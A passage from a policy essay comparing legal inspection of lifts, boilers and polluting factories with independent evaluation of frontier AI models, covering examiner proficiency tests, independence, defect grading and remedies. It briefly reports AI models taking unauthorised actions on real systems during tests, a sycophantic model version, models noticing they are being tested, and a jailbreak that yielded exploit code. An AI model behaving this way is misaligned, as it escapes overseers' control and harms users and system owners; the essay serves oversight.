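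- a filter that is switched off for one type of account;
- instructions that make the system more likely to move money without asking.

Other test systems would be sound, or would have a harmless oddity such as ending every answer with a proverb. Without these, a team that reported a serious defect in every system would get full marks. The oddities would also test whether the examiner can judge how much a defect matters, which is the second half of the British definition.

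Each team would use its own staff and tools, with a fixed amount of time and a stated level of access. It would not know how many systems were defective. For each system, it would have to report any defects, how dangerous they were, and what it had been unable to test.

The aerospace standard would be too demanding. A good team that finds 95 per cent of defects would have only a 23 per cent chance of finding 29 out of 29. At the lowest estimate for a full audit, $300,000, examining 29 defective systems would also cost $8.7 million. A more practical test might have eight defective systems and eight sound ones, allow two days for each, and require the team to find at least seven of the defects with no more than one false alarm. On the defects, the chances of reaching the pass mark would be:

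| Share of defects the team finds on average | Chance of finding at least seven of eight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 81% |

This test would exclude most weak teams, though a mediocre one could still pass by luck. It would measure only overall performance. With two defects of each kind, a team could miss one of the two hidden objectives and still pass, so its certificate should list the result for each kind. A team that wanted recognition only for hacking tests would need to be tested on eight systems with hacking-related defects.

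Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, or just different from them. HSE dealt with this by including a real boiler that had failed inspection. The AI equivalent would be a model version that its developer withdrew because something was wrong with it. The version of GPT-4o that flattered users is too well known to be a fair test, but developers probably have others that nobody outside the company has heard of.

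Examiners may also try harder when they know they are taking a test. An earlier European study cited by McGrath and colleagues found that inspectors' detection rates differed substantially from day to day, and even between morning and afternoon, with tiredness a likely cause. The organisers could therefore sometimes plant a defect in an examiner's ordinary work, with the developer's agreement and on a copy of the system that no customer uses.

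The organisers would have to keep the test systems secret and replace them often, because a team that has seen the answers can pass without any skill. A public body such as AISI could run the test, because it can train models, keep secrets and work with several developers. New ways of hiding and finding defects appear so quickly that a pass should probably last no more than a year. If a team fails, its clients should learn which kinds of defect it missed, because models it has already passed may have defects of the same kinds.

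## Keeping the examiner independent

In Britain, LOLER allows the person who examines a crane to work for the company that owns it. HSE accepts an in-house examiner who is independent and impartial enough to judge the crane objectively and has the authority to take it out of use, even when the site most needs it. HSE rules out anyone who also does the crane's routine maintenance.

An in-house examiner can be freer to report a fault than an outside one. An engineer with a secure salary and a manager who backs him loses nothing by condemning his employer's crane, but a small inspection firm that condemns the same crane may lose its largest customer.

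### Grades of independence

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard UKAS uses for inspection companies, recognises three types of inspection body. The AI counterparts are approximate.

| Type | Its other involvement with the equipment | Whom it may inspect for | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None: it does not design, make, supply, install, own, use or maintain what it inspects | Anyone | Outside evaluator with no other business with the developer |
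| B | It is a separate part of an organisation that does some of these things | Only that organisation | Developer's testing department, with its own management |
| C | It is an identifiable part of such an organisation, but not necessarily a separate one | That organisation or others | AI company that tests its own models and other companies' |

A type C body must at least make sure that nobody inspects an item they designed or made. The standard also forbids all three types of body from paying inspectors in a way that influences their results.

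These grades are based on what else the examiner does, so they work well for excluding people who would be checking their own work. They are much less useful for identifying examiners who depend on a customer. A type A company can earn all its income from the owners whose equipment it inspects, and those owners can hire a different company.

### Five powers over an examiner

Dependence on a customer is easier to see if five questions are kept apart:

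- Who chooses the examiner? A developer with a free choice can pick the one known for gentle reports.
- Who pays? An examiner may soften a finding to protect the next fee, even if this year's fee is fixed.
- Who controls access? A developer can leave the worst logs out of the folder.
- Who may publish? A finding that the developer can suppress puts little pressure on it.
- Who can end the contract? An examiner who expects to stay can afford to be unpopular.

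A British lift owner chooses the examiner, pays the bill and can hire somebody else next time. But the owner can't lawfully run the lift without an examination, and the examiner decides what the report says. American AI developers start with the same three powers as the lift owner, and can also decide whether an examination happens and what the report says. They give up some of these five powers by contract.

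### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since the 1990s, Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory hired its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules. The other plants went on hiring auditors as before. The new rules changed four things:

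- The experimenters assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, which the economists call back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the back-checks earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), they reported 7 per cent of plants over the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Out of every 100 plants, 93 therefore got a clean report, and even if all the adverse reports were right, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. A clean report then lowered the chance that a plant was in breach only from 59 per cent to 56 per cent.

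Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully at those under the new rules. These firms evidently already knew how to measure pollution, so more training would not have solved the problem.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of action by the regulator. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state.

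For AI, the main weakness of this evidence is that the experiment made all four changes at once, so it can't show how much central payment would achieve if developers still chose their examiners. The back-checks also relied on a measurement that was easy to repeat. A technician can put another probe in a chimney, but two competent teams may disagree in good faith about whether a model is deceptive.

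### Lenient inspectors elsewhere

Competition for customers can make auditors lenient even when no one offers a bribe. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby, where drivers could easily go elsewhere for a pass, passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

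Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found a similar pattern in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a study of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit instead of the buyer, and when they had personally audited the factory before. The auditors weren't randomly assigned, so differences between factories may explain part of this pattern, but the payment result agrees with Gujarat's.

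The market for AI examiners is smaller on both sides. A developer can't easily replace a team that knows how to detect deception, which gives the team some bargaining power. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a team that falls out with one loses access to a large share of the models it could examine.

### METR at Anthropic

METR has removed the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing the developers' money. It also does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR says donations pay for nearly all of its work, and a contract with the European AI Office pays for a small part. Its donors include AISI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably keep operating after a dispute with any one developer.

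METR accepts free tokens from the companies it assesses and uses them for general research as well as assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Free tokens are a mild form of this dependence. Losing them would cost METR money, though it could presumably buy at least some of what it needs.

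In October, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions.

The first large test of these terms was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports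 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly, and neither can Parliament. On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted version, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

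That makes METR's independence important. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

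METR's published findings are some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such behaviour would have been unusual among the auditors in Gujarat. But neither finding required Anthropic to withdraw a profitable model, which is when an examiner would face the most pressure.

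### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI used to keep much tighter control over what its evaluators published. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required evaluators to get written approval before publishing, and made even their own terms confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, though some declined, and it never made payment depend on the results.

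The agreements that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 are more open. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one of them:

- Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and selected internal evaluations of alignment.
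- OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks, but Transluce takes no fee.
- Transluce can ask for more access. OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.
- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. It can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions.
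- The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings and can hear complaints.

The two organisations also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. No money depends on it, but Transluce presumably wants the better access, and OpenAI will still be deciding whether to grant it when the first report comes out. The prospect of renewal can therefore influence an unpaid examiner too.

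Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

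Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in May. Apollo can publish this if it finds it in the logs. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm it. OpenAI may decline. Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company delay or weaken a finding that only a person could have revealed.

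METR's assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will study models' internal activity to help monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This work is useful, but closer to maintenance than to thorough examination. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. An examiner would have a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it.

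In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

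### The dismissal of three safety researchers

An approved list matters more if employees fear the consequences of speaking. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not describe the breaches in more detail.

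Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

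The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even by someone whose job is to talk to outsiders. But an employee who reads about the case can't tell which disclosures to METR were acceptable. The safest response is to say less, which is what the three researchers feared would happen.

Staff can at least see from OpenAI's later rules that some conversations are approved in advance. A better rule would list what employees may always tell an examiner, such as any safeguard that has failed, and protect them from discipline for disclosing it in good faith. The examiner could then follow up the details while keeping them confidential. Employees would still need to be careful with customers' data and with security secrets that the examiner has no reason to see.

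### What the Evaluator Forum asked for

Two months before OpenAI's announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists five conditions. Evaluators should be independent and keep editorial control. Each company should have several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence, with only time-limited redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and intellectual property. They should be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. They should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk work, including private conversations with staff.

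OpenAI meets the condition about using several evaluators but not the one on access, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models also seems broader than the letter would allow. Anthropic comes closer to meeting the access condition. But it uses Accenture as an evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude. That is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

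Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they would benefit from longer and better-funded contracts. Even so, the letter lets developers choose their evaluators, which was the power that mattered most in Gujarat. It forbids only payments that depend on the findings. A factory in Gujarat did not need a contract that punished bad readings, because it could hire a different auditor the next year.

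Government institutes face different pressures. Taxpayers fund AISI, so it has no fee to protect, but it relies on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The British government may also want those developers to invest in the country. White's letter refusing to give MPs the unredacted report ends by praising Anthropic's partnership with the government, including its work with AISI. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation.

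| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who controls access | Who decides what to publish | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British lift examination | Owner | Owner | Owner, under a legal duty to have the lift examined | Law sets the contents of the report; examiner makes the findings | Owner, who must then hire another examiner |
| Gujarat under the new rules | Random draw | Central fund | Plant, under the regulator's rules | Auditor reports to the regulator | Scheme's organisers |
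| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR's donors; Anthropic gives tokens | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions | Either side |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on internal-only models | Ends after six weeks unless both agree to more |
| AISI before a release | AISI and the developer | Taxpayers | Mainly the developer | AISI, within agreed limits | Either side |

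Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, but the developer still hires them.

### Knowledge and dependence

An examiner who stays outside the company may be impartial but learn very little. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on how the company runs a model, for example whether its monitors cover every internal use and what staff do when one raises an alarm. To check this, an examiner has to read the company's records and question its staff. Von Arx says that employees "help you find your blind spots". Without internal data, METR couldn't have estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

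Developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An examiner that holds several developers' secrets is still an attractive target, and conducting the examination on the developer's own machines reduces that risk.

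But the factory audits suggest that familiarity weakens audits, and Maurice Chiodo makes the same point when he warns about auditors who have a desk and friends in the building. A sensible compromise is to give the examiner close access to the evidence while giving the developer no control over the examiner's career, income or next assignment.

Publication can compensate for some dependence. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider can inspect sensitive internals and report only the conclusion, which lends credibility to a developer's claim without exposing its secrets. Cotra, a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from an "overly-friendly" one. She thought METR's report on the Hugging Face hack came fairly close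 to this. The Anthropic report about ten weeks later did not, because of the redactions.

Other experts can catch a lenient examiner if the evidence is public. When the evidence has to stay secret, readers can rely only on the examiner's independence, so the developer should have less say in choosing the examiner. One way to do this would be to have a second examiner, whom the developer did not choose, read the redacted evidence and publish whether it supports the first report.

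### Four remedies

Under a pooled-fee system, every developer would pay into a fund that pays the examiners. Suppose five developers each have four models examined twice a year at $1 million per examination. The total cost is $40 million, or $8 million each, which is 1.6 per cent of revenue for a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest companies. Donations have given METR similar protection, but donors can lose interest, while a compulsory levy continues. A fund achieves less if developers still choose the examiner, because examiners still benefit from being chosen.

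*Assignment by a regulator.* The regulator would keep a list of teams that had passed a proficiency test for a particular danger, remove any with a conflict of interest, and draw one at random. The developer could then no longer choose its own examiner. This method needs enough qualified teams. If the list for biology had only three, developers would soon know all of them well. A regulator under political pressure might also let weak teams onto the list.

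Companies could take a step towards this now. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to let a committee of independent directors hire their financial auditor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already receives Transluce's unredacted findings, so OpenAI could also let the committee appoint and dismiss the assessors. This would be a little like British in-house examination, where the examiner works within the organisation but doesn't answer to the managers whose product is being examined.

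*Rotation.* American law requires the lead partner on a company's financial audit to step down after five years. That is much too long for AI, since several generations of models would be released and retired in that time. Replacing the whole team at each rotation would waste knowledge, because examiners can need a long time to study a system. METR spent eleven weeks on a single question at Anthropic. Changing a third of the team every four months would bring in new people while keeping some who know the systems. The factory study found the effect in individual auditors, which is some reason to rotate the people before the organisation.

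A regulator would have a different team repeat a random share of examinations, as in Gujarat. Suppose honestly reporting a bad result would cost an examiner $600,000 in future profit. If the regulator repeats one examination in five, and a repeat has an even chance of exposing a hidden finding, an examiner who hides one has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. To outweigh the gain from hiding it, the penalty would have to exceed $600,000 / 0.1, or $6 million, which could bankrupt a small organisation.

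A single defect found only by the second team doesn't prove that the first examiner was lenient. HSE's ultrasonic inspectors found 56 per cent of flaws on average. If two AI examiners did equally well and missed defects independently, the second would find a defect that the first had honestly missed in 0.44 × 0.56, or about 25 per cent, of cases. A regulator should instead look for an examiner who finds far fewer defects in paid work than in blind trials. It could also reduce the temptation to be lenient by assigning examiners at random, because an examiner who can't win or lose the client's next contract no longer has $600,000 at stake.

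## Reporting defects and acting on a failed examination

When an examiner tells the owner of a lift that it has a dangerous defect, the owner must take the lift out of use, whatever the cost. American and European AI laws don't require anyone to take a model out of use when an outside examiner reports such a defect.

### What follows a defect in a lift or a boiler

Suppose an examiner finds that a lift's brake might not hold a full car. Regulation 10 of LOLER, *Reports and defects*, requires him to notify the employer "forthwith", and HSE expects him to do so by word of mouth. The employer must then keep the lift out of use until the brake is repaired. The rule depends on the examiner's opinion, so the employer can't keep the lift running while disputing it.

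The examiner then writes a signed report "as soon as is practicable" and sends it to the employer and, if the equipment is hired, to the hire firm. If there is an existing or imminent risk of serious personal injury, the examiner must also send a copy to the enforcing authority, which is HSE for hired equipment and usually the local council for an office's own lift. Officials can then check whether the employer has dealt with the risk.

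For a less urgent defect, the examiner sets a deadline for repair. If a rope is worn but still sound, the examiner states when it could become dangerous, and the employer may use the lift until then. After that date, the employer must stop using the lift unless the rope has been replaced.

HSE wants dangerous defects included in the written report even when the owner deals with them immediately, for example by destroying a damaged sling. Without that record, a site might ruin a sling every month without anyone noticing the pattern.

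*The Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000* have a separate rule for imminent danger. The examiner must immediately give the user a written report specifying the necessary repairs, modifications or changes to the operating conditions. The user may not operate the system until these changes have been made. If the danger affects only a separate part of the system, the ban applies only to that part. The examiner must send the same details to the enforcing authority within 14 days of finishing the examination.

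The option of changing the operating conditions would be useful for AI. Just as an owner may be able to run a weakened boiler at a lower pressure, a bank may be able to keep its assistant running without permission to move money. But 14 days would be too long for the authority to wait for its copy, and one day would be more sensible. A boiler that is switched off endangers nobody in the meantime, but a trick that defeats one model's filters may also work on other companies' models.

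### What the report should contain

Schedule 1 of LOLER lists 11 items for the report. The table groups them and suggests an AI version of each.

| Lifting equipment | AI model in use |
|---|---|
| Employer's name and the address of the premises | Developer, deploying company, and the services through which people reach the system |
| Details that identify the equipment | Hashes of the weights, instructions, tools, filters and access rules |
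| Date of the last examination | The same, with the version examined then |
| Safe working load | Uses, tools, types of user and computing budget for which the conclusions hold |
| Reason for the examination, and whether the equipment is safe to operate | The same, with a separate answer for each access tier |
| Each dangerous defect and the repair it needs | Each defect, how often it appeared in how many trials, and what a remedy must achieve |
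| Each defect that could become dangerous, by when, and the repair | The same, with the assumptions behind the date |
| Details of any tests | Tests, scoring rules, level of access, and signs that the model recognised a test |
| Latest date for the next examination | The same, with the events that would bring it forward |
| Examiner's name, qualifications and employer, a signature and the date | The same, with who chose and paid the examiner |

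An AI report also needs to list what the examiner asked for and did not get. A lift owner cannot easily hide the brake from an examiner on site, but a developer can withhold a log without the report's readers ever knowing it exists.

Some of the report has to stay secret, because an exact description of a successful attack would let others repeat it. The examiner could put the attack in a sealed annex for the developer and the authority, and publish the defect's grade, the deadline and the version affected. The authority should get the full report. In Illinois, officials who ask for an audit report get it with the developer's redactions, so they could lack the details they need to check a repair.

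### Grades of AI defect

LOLER effectively grades findings by how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen. The same grades work for AI, with one added for inconclusive tests. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Grade | AI example | What the dutyholder must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent risk of serious harm | A prompt already circulating online gets detailed help with a pathogen | Switch off the affected part; examiner informs the authority | At once; authority within a day |
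| Dangerous now | A fraud filter is off for one type of account | Keep those accounts off the system until the filter works | At once |
| Could become dangerous | A model's hacking score is approaching the danger threshold | Strengthen the safeguards | Date in the report, or earlier if the score jumps |
| Inconclusive | A clean conduct test in which the model often mentioned being tested | Give the examiner better access or help to build a better test | 30 days, with no new tools or users meanwhile |
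| Observation | The assistant refuses harmless questions about tax | Nothing compulsory | None |

The most difficult findings to grade are jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring each one on four criteria:

- *Capability gain*: how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
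- *Breadth*: how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization*: how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- *Discoverability*: how easily somebody could find or obtain it.

Capability gain and breadth measure how much an attacker gets from a defect. Ease and discoverability measure how soon the defect could cause harm. LOLER similarly distinguishes a defect that is already dangerous from one that could become dangerous.

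A defect's discoverability can change overnight. A jailbreak that only three specialists know about on Monday may be on a public forum on Tuesday. An examiner who gives a developer 60 days to fix a secret jailbreak should make that period end as soon as somebody publishes it.

Measuring the capability a model adds beyond existing tools is reasonable up to a point, because withdrawing one model achieves little if five others will do the same thing. But if every developer compares its model with competitors' models, they could all leave the same defect in place, and the standard would fall each time someone released a more capable model with weak safeguards. An examiner should therefore report the absolute danger as well as the added capability, and tell the authority when several models share a defect.

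### Remedies and what they cost users

| Remedy | When it suits | Cost to users | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter safeguards | A filter can recognise the attack | More harmless requests blocked | Attackers can vary the attack |
| Removing a tool or permission | The harm depends on that tool | Loss of one function | The model can still give harmful advice |
| Restricting users | The ability is useful to some people and dangerous in other hands | Honest people excluded or asked to prove who they are | Thieves can use somebody else's account |
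| Returning to an earlier version | An update introduced the defect | Loss of improvements; connected software may stop working | Old defects come back |
| Withdrawal | Nothing less removes the danger | Loss of the whole service | Users may move to a less safe model |

Tightening a filter is often the quickest remedy, but it can also block many honest users. Suppose the bank's assistant has 100,000 conversations a day, 20 of them attempts at fraud. A stricter setting stops 99 per cent of those attempts instead of 90 per cent, but wrongly blocks 2 per cent of honest customers instead of 0.5 per cent. The bank would turn away about 1,500 more honest customers a day to stop roughly two more frauds. If each fraud cost a customer $20,000, the stricter setting would save $24 for each extra customer blocked, which might be worthwhile. If each cost $500, it would save only 60 cents, and the bank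 should look for a more precise remedy.

Restricting users only works if the company can tell them apart. Banks verify who their customers are, but many AI services have little more than an email address and a payment card for each user. A developer that expects to need this remedy should set up identity checks in advance.

OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o with an earlier one. To do this, a developer must still have the old weights, instructions and filters, and enough computing power to serve everyone. Software that customers have built around the new version must also work with the old one. An examination scheme could require a yearly rehearsal in which the developer moves a small share of its traffic to the earlier version and back.

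The earlier version may share the defect, or have another fault that led the developer to replace it. The examiner should try the attack on the earlier version before anyone depends on it. This test usually takes hours. The version kept in reserve should also have a current examination report.

### Weights that nobody can recall

All of these remedies depend on the developer running the model on computers it controls. If it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy on a machine that never connects to the developer's. The developer can release a repaired version and ask hosting companies to remove the old one. This will protect people who want to be protected, but someone who downloaded the model for its dangerous abilities has no reason to install the repair.

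A manufacturer that recalls a car can usually trace the owners, and most of them want the defect fixed. There is no register of who holds a model's published weights, and people make altered copies under new names. Thieves can also alter and rename stolen weights that were never published. A regulator could order companies in its jurisdiction to stop offering a published model, but it couldn't find every private copy.

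If an open-weight model has learned to exploit a particular flaw in hospital software, it may be most useful to tell the company that makes the software. The examination before release also has to be stricter than for a hosted model. The examiner should test what the model can do after fine-tuning, because users will be able to remove any safeguard the developer adds later.

### How companies have responded to bad findings

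*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, traces what happened after outsiders tested AI models. Stephen Casper and his three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, the researchers classed 211 as adverse test results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

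The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent. A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and attributed it to the finding. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

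Companies may have fixed some of the 86 per cent of significant findings recorded as having no response, because a developer that quietly repairs a filter counts as not responding, and companies may prefer not to advertise the flaws they fix. But neither customers nor the person who found the fault can tell a quiet repair from no repair. The authors conclude that formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. LOLER already has the beginnings of such a procedure. Its report gives a named employer a defect to fix, and the employer can't lawfully use the equipment until it is fixed, whereas an academic paper about jailbreaks doesn't require anyone to act.

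Companies sometimes respond in public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the month after it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests. AISI had also reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it planned to have METR review the incidents independently.

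Other defects can go unreported because nobody notices them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers (automated filters) for eleven months. It then raised its earlier estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. At least one six-monthly examination would have taken place in that time, but it would have helped only if the examiner had tested the part of the service with the gap.

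METR's review of the same document shows how awkward an inconclusive result can be. In one section of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developer did not intend, was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

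The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

METR's reasoning was like saying that a crane will probably hold because nobody has yet lifted anything heavy with it. That is a reason to keep using the crane for light loads, but to prohibit heavier ones until it has been properly examined. An "inconclusive" grade would impose a similar limit by requiring Anthropic to supply better evidence before it deployed a more capable model. At present, METR's criticism puts some public pressure on Anthropic but does not oblige it to act.

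### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards so that the partners could use it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to block every foreign national from using the two models, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

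The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to infer that the government had heard about a jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the hacking ability that made Mythos unusual.

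Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, writes that the decision to lift the controls followed a Commerce Department review.

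On this evidence, the withdrawal looks out of proportion to the defect. If much weaker models could do the same, an examiner using the grades above would probably have set a deadline for fixing the jailbreak, or only recorded an observation. But most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in minimising the problem, and officials may have known something they could not publish.

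The order was a poor remedy even if the danger was serious. It restricted foreigners, although an American could have used the same jailbreak, because export controls are for regulating who gets a technology, not for repairing it. An equipment examiner would have had to describe the defect and specify the repair. Anthropic could then have started on the right classifier that evening, and perhaps sent only hacking-related requests to Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

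The case shows that a developer can stop a hosted model within hours and that government testers can check a repair in under three weeks.

### Who may order a stop

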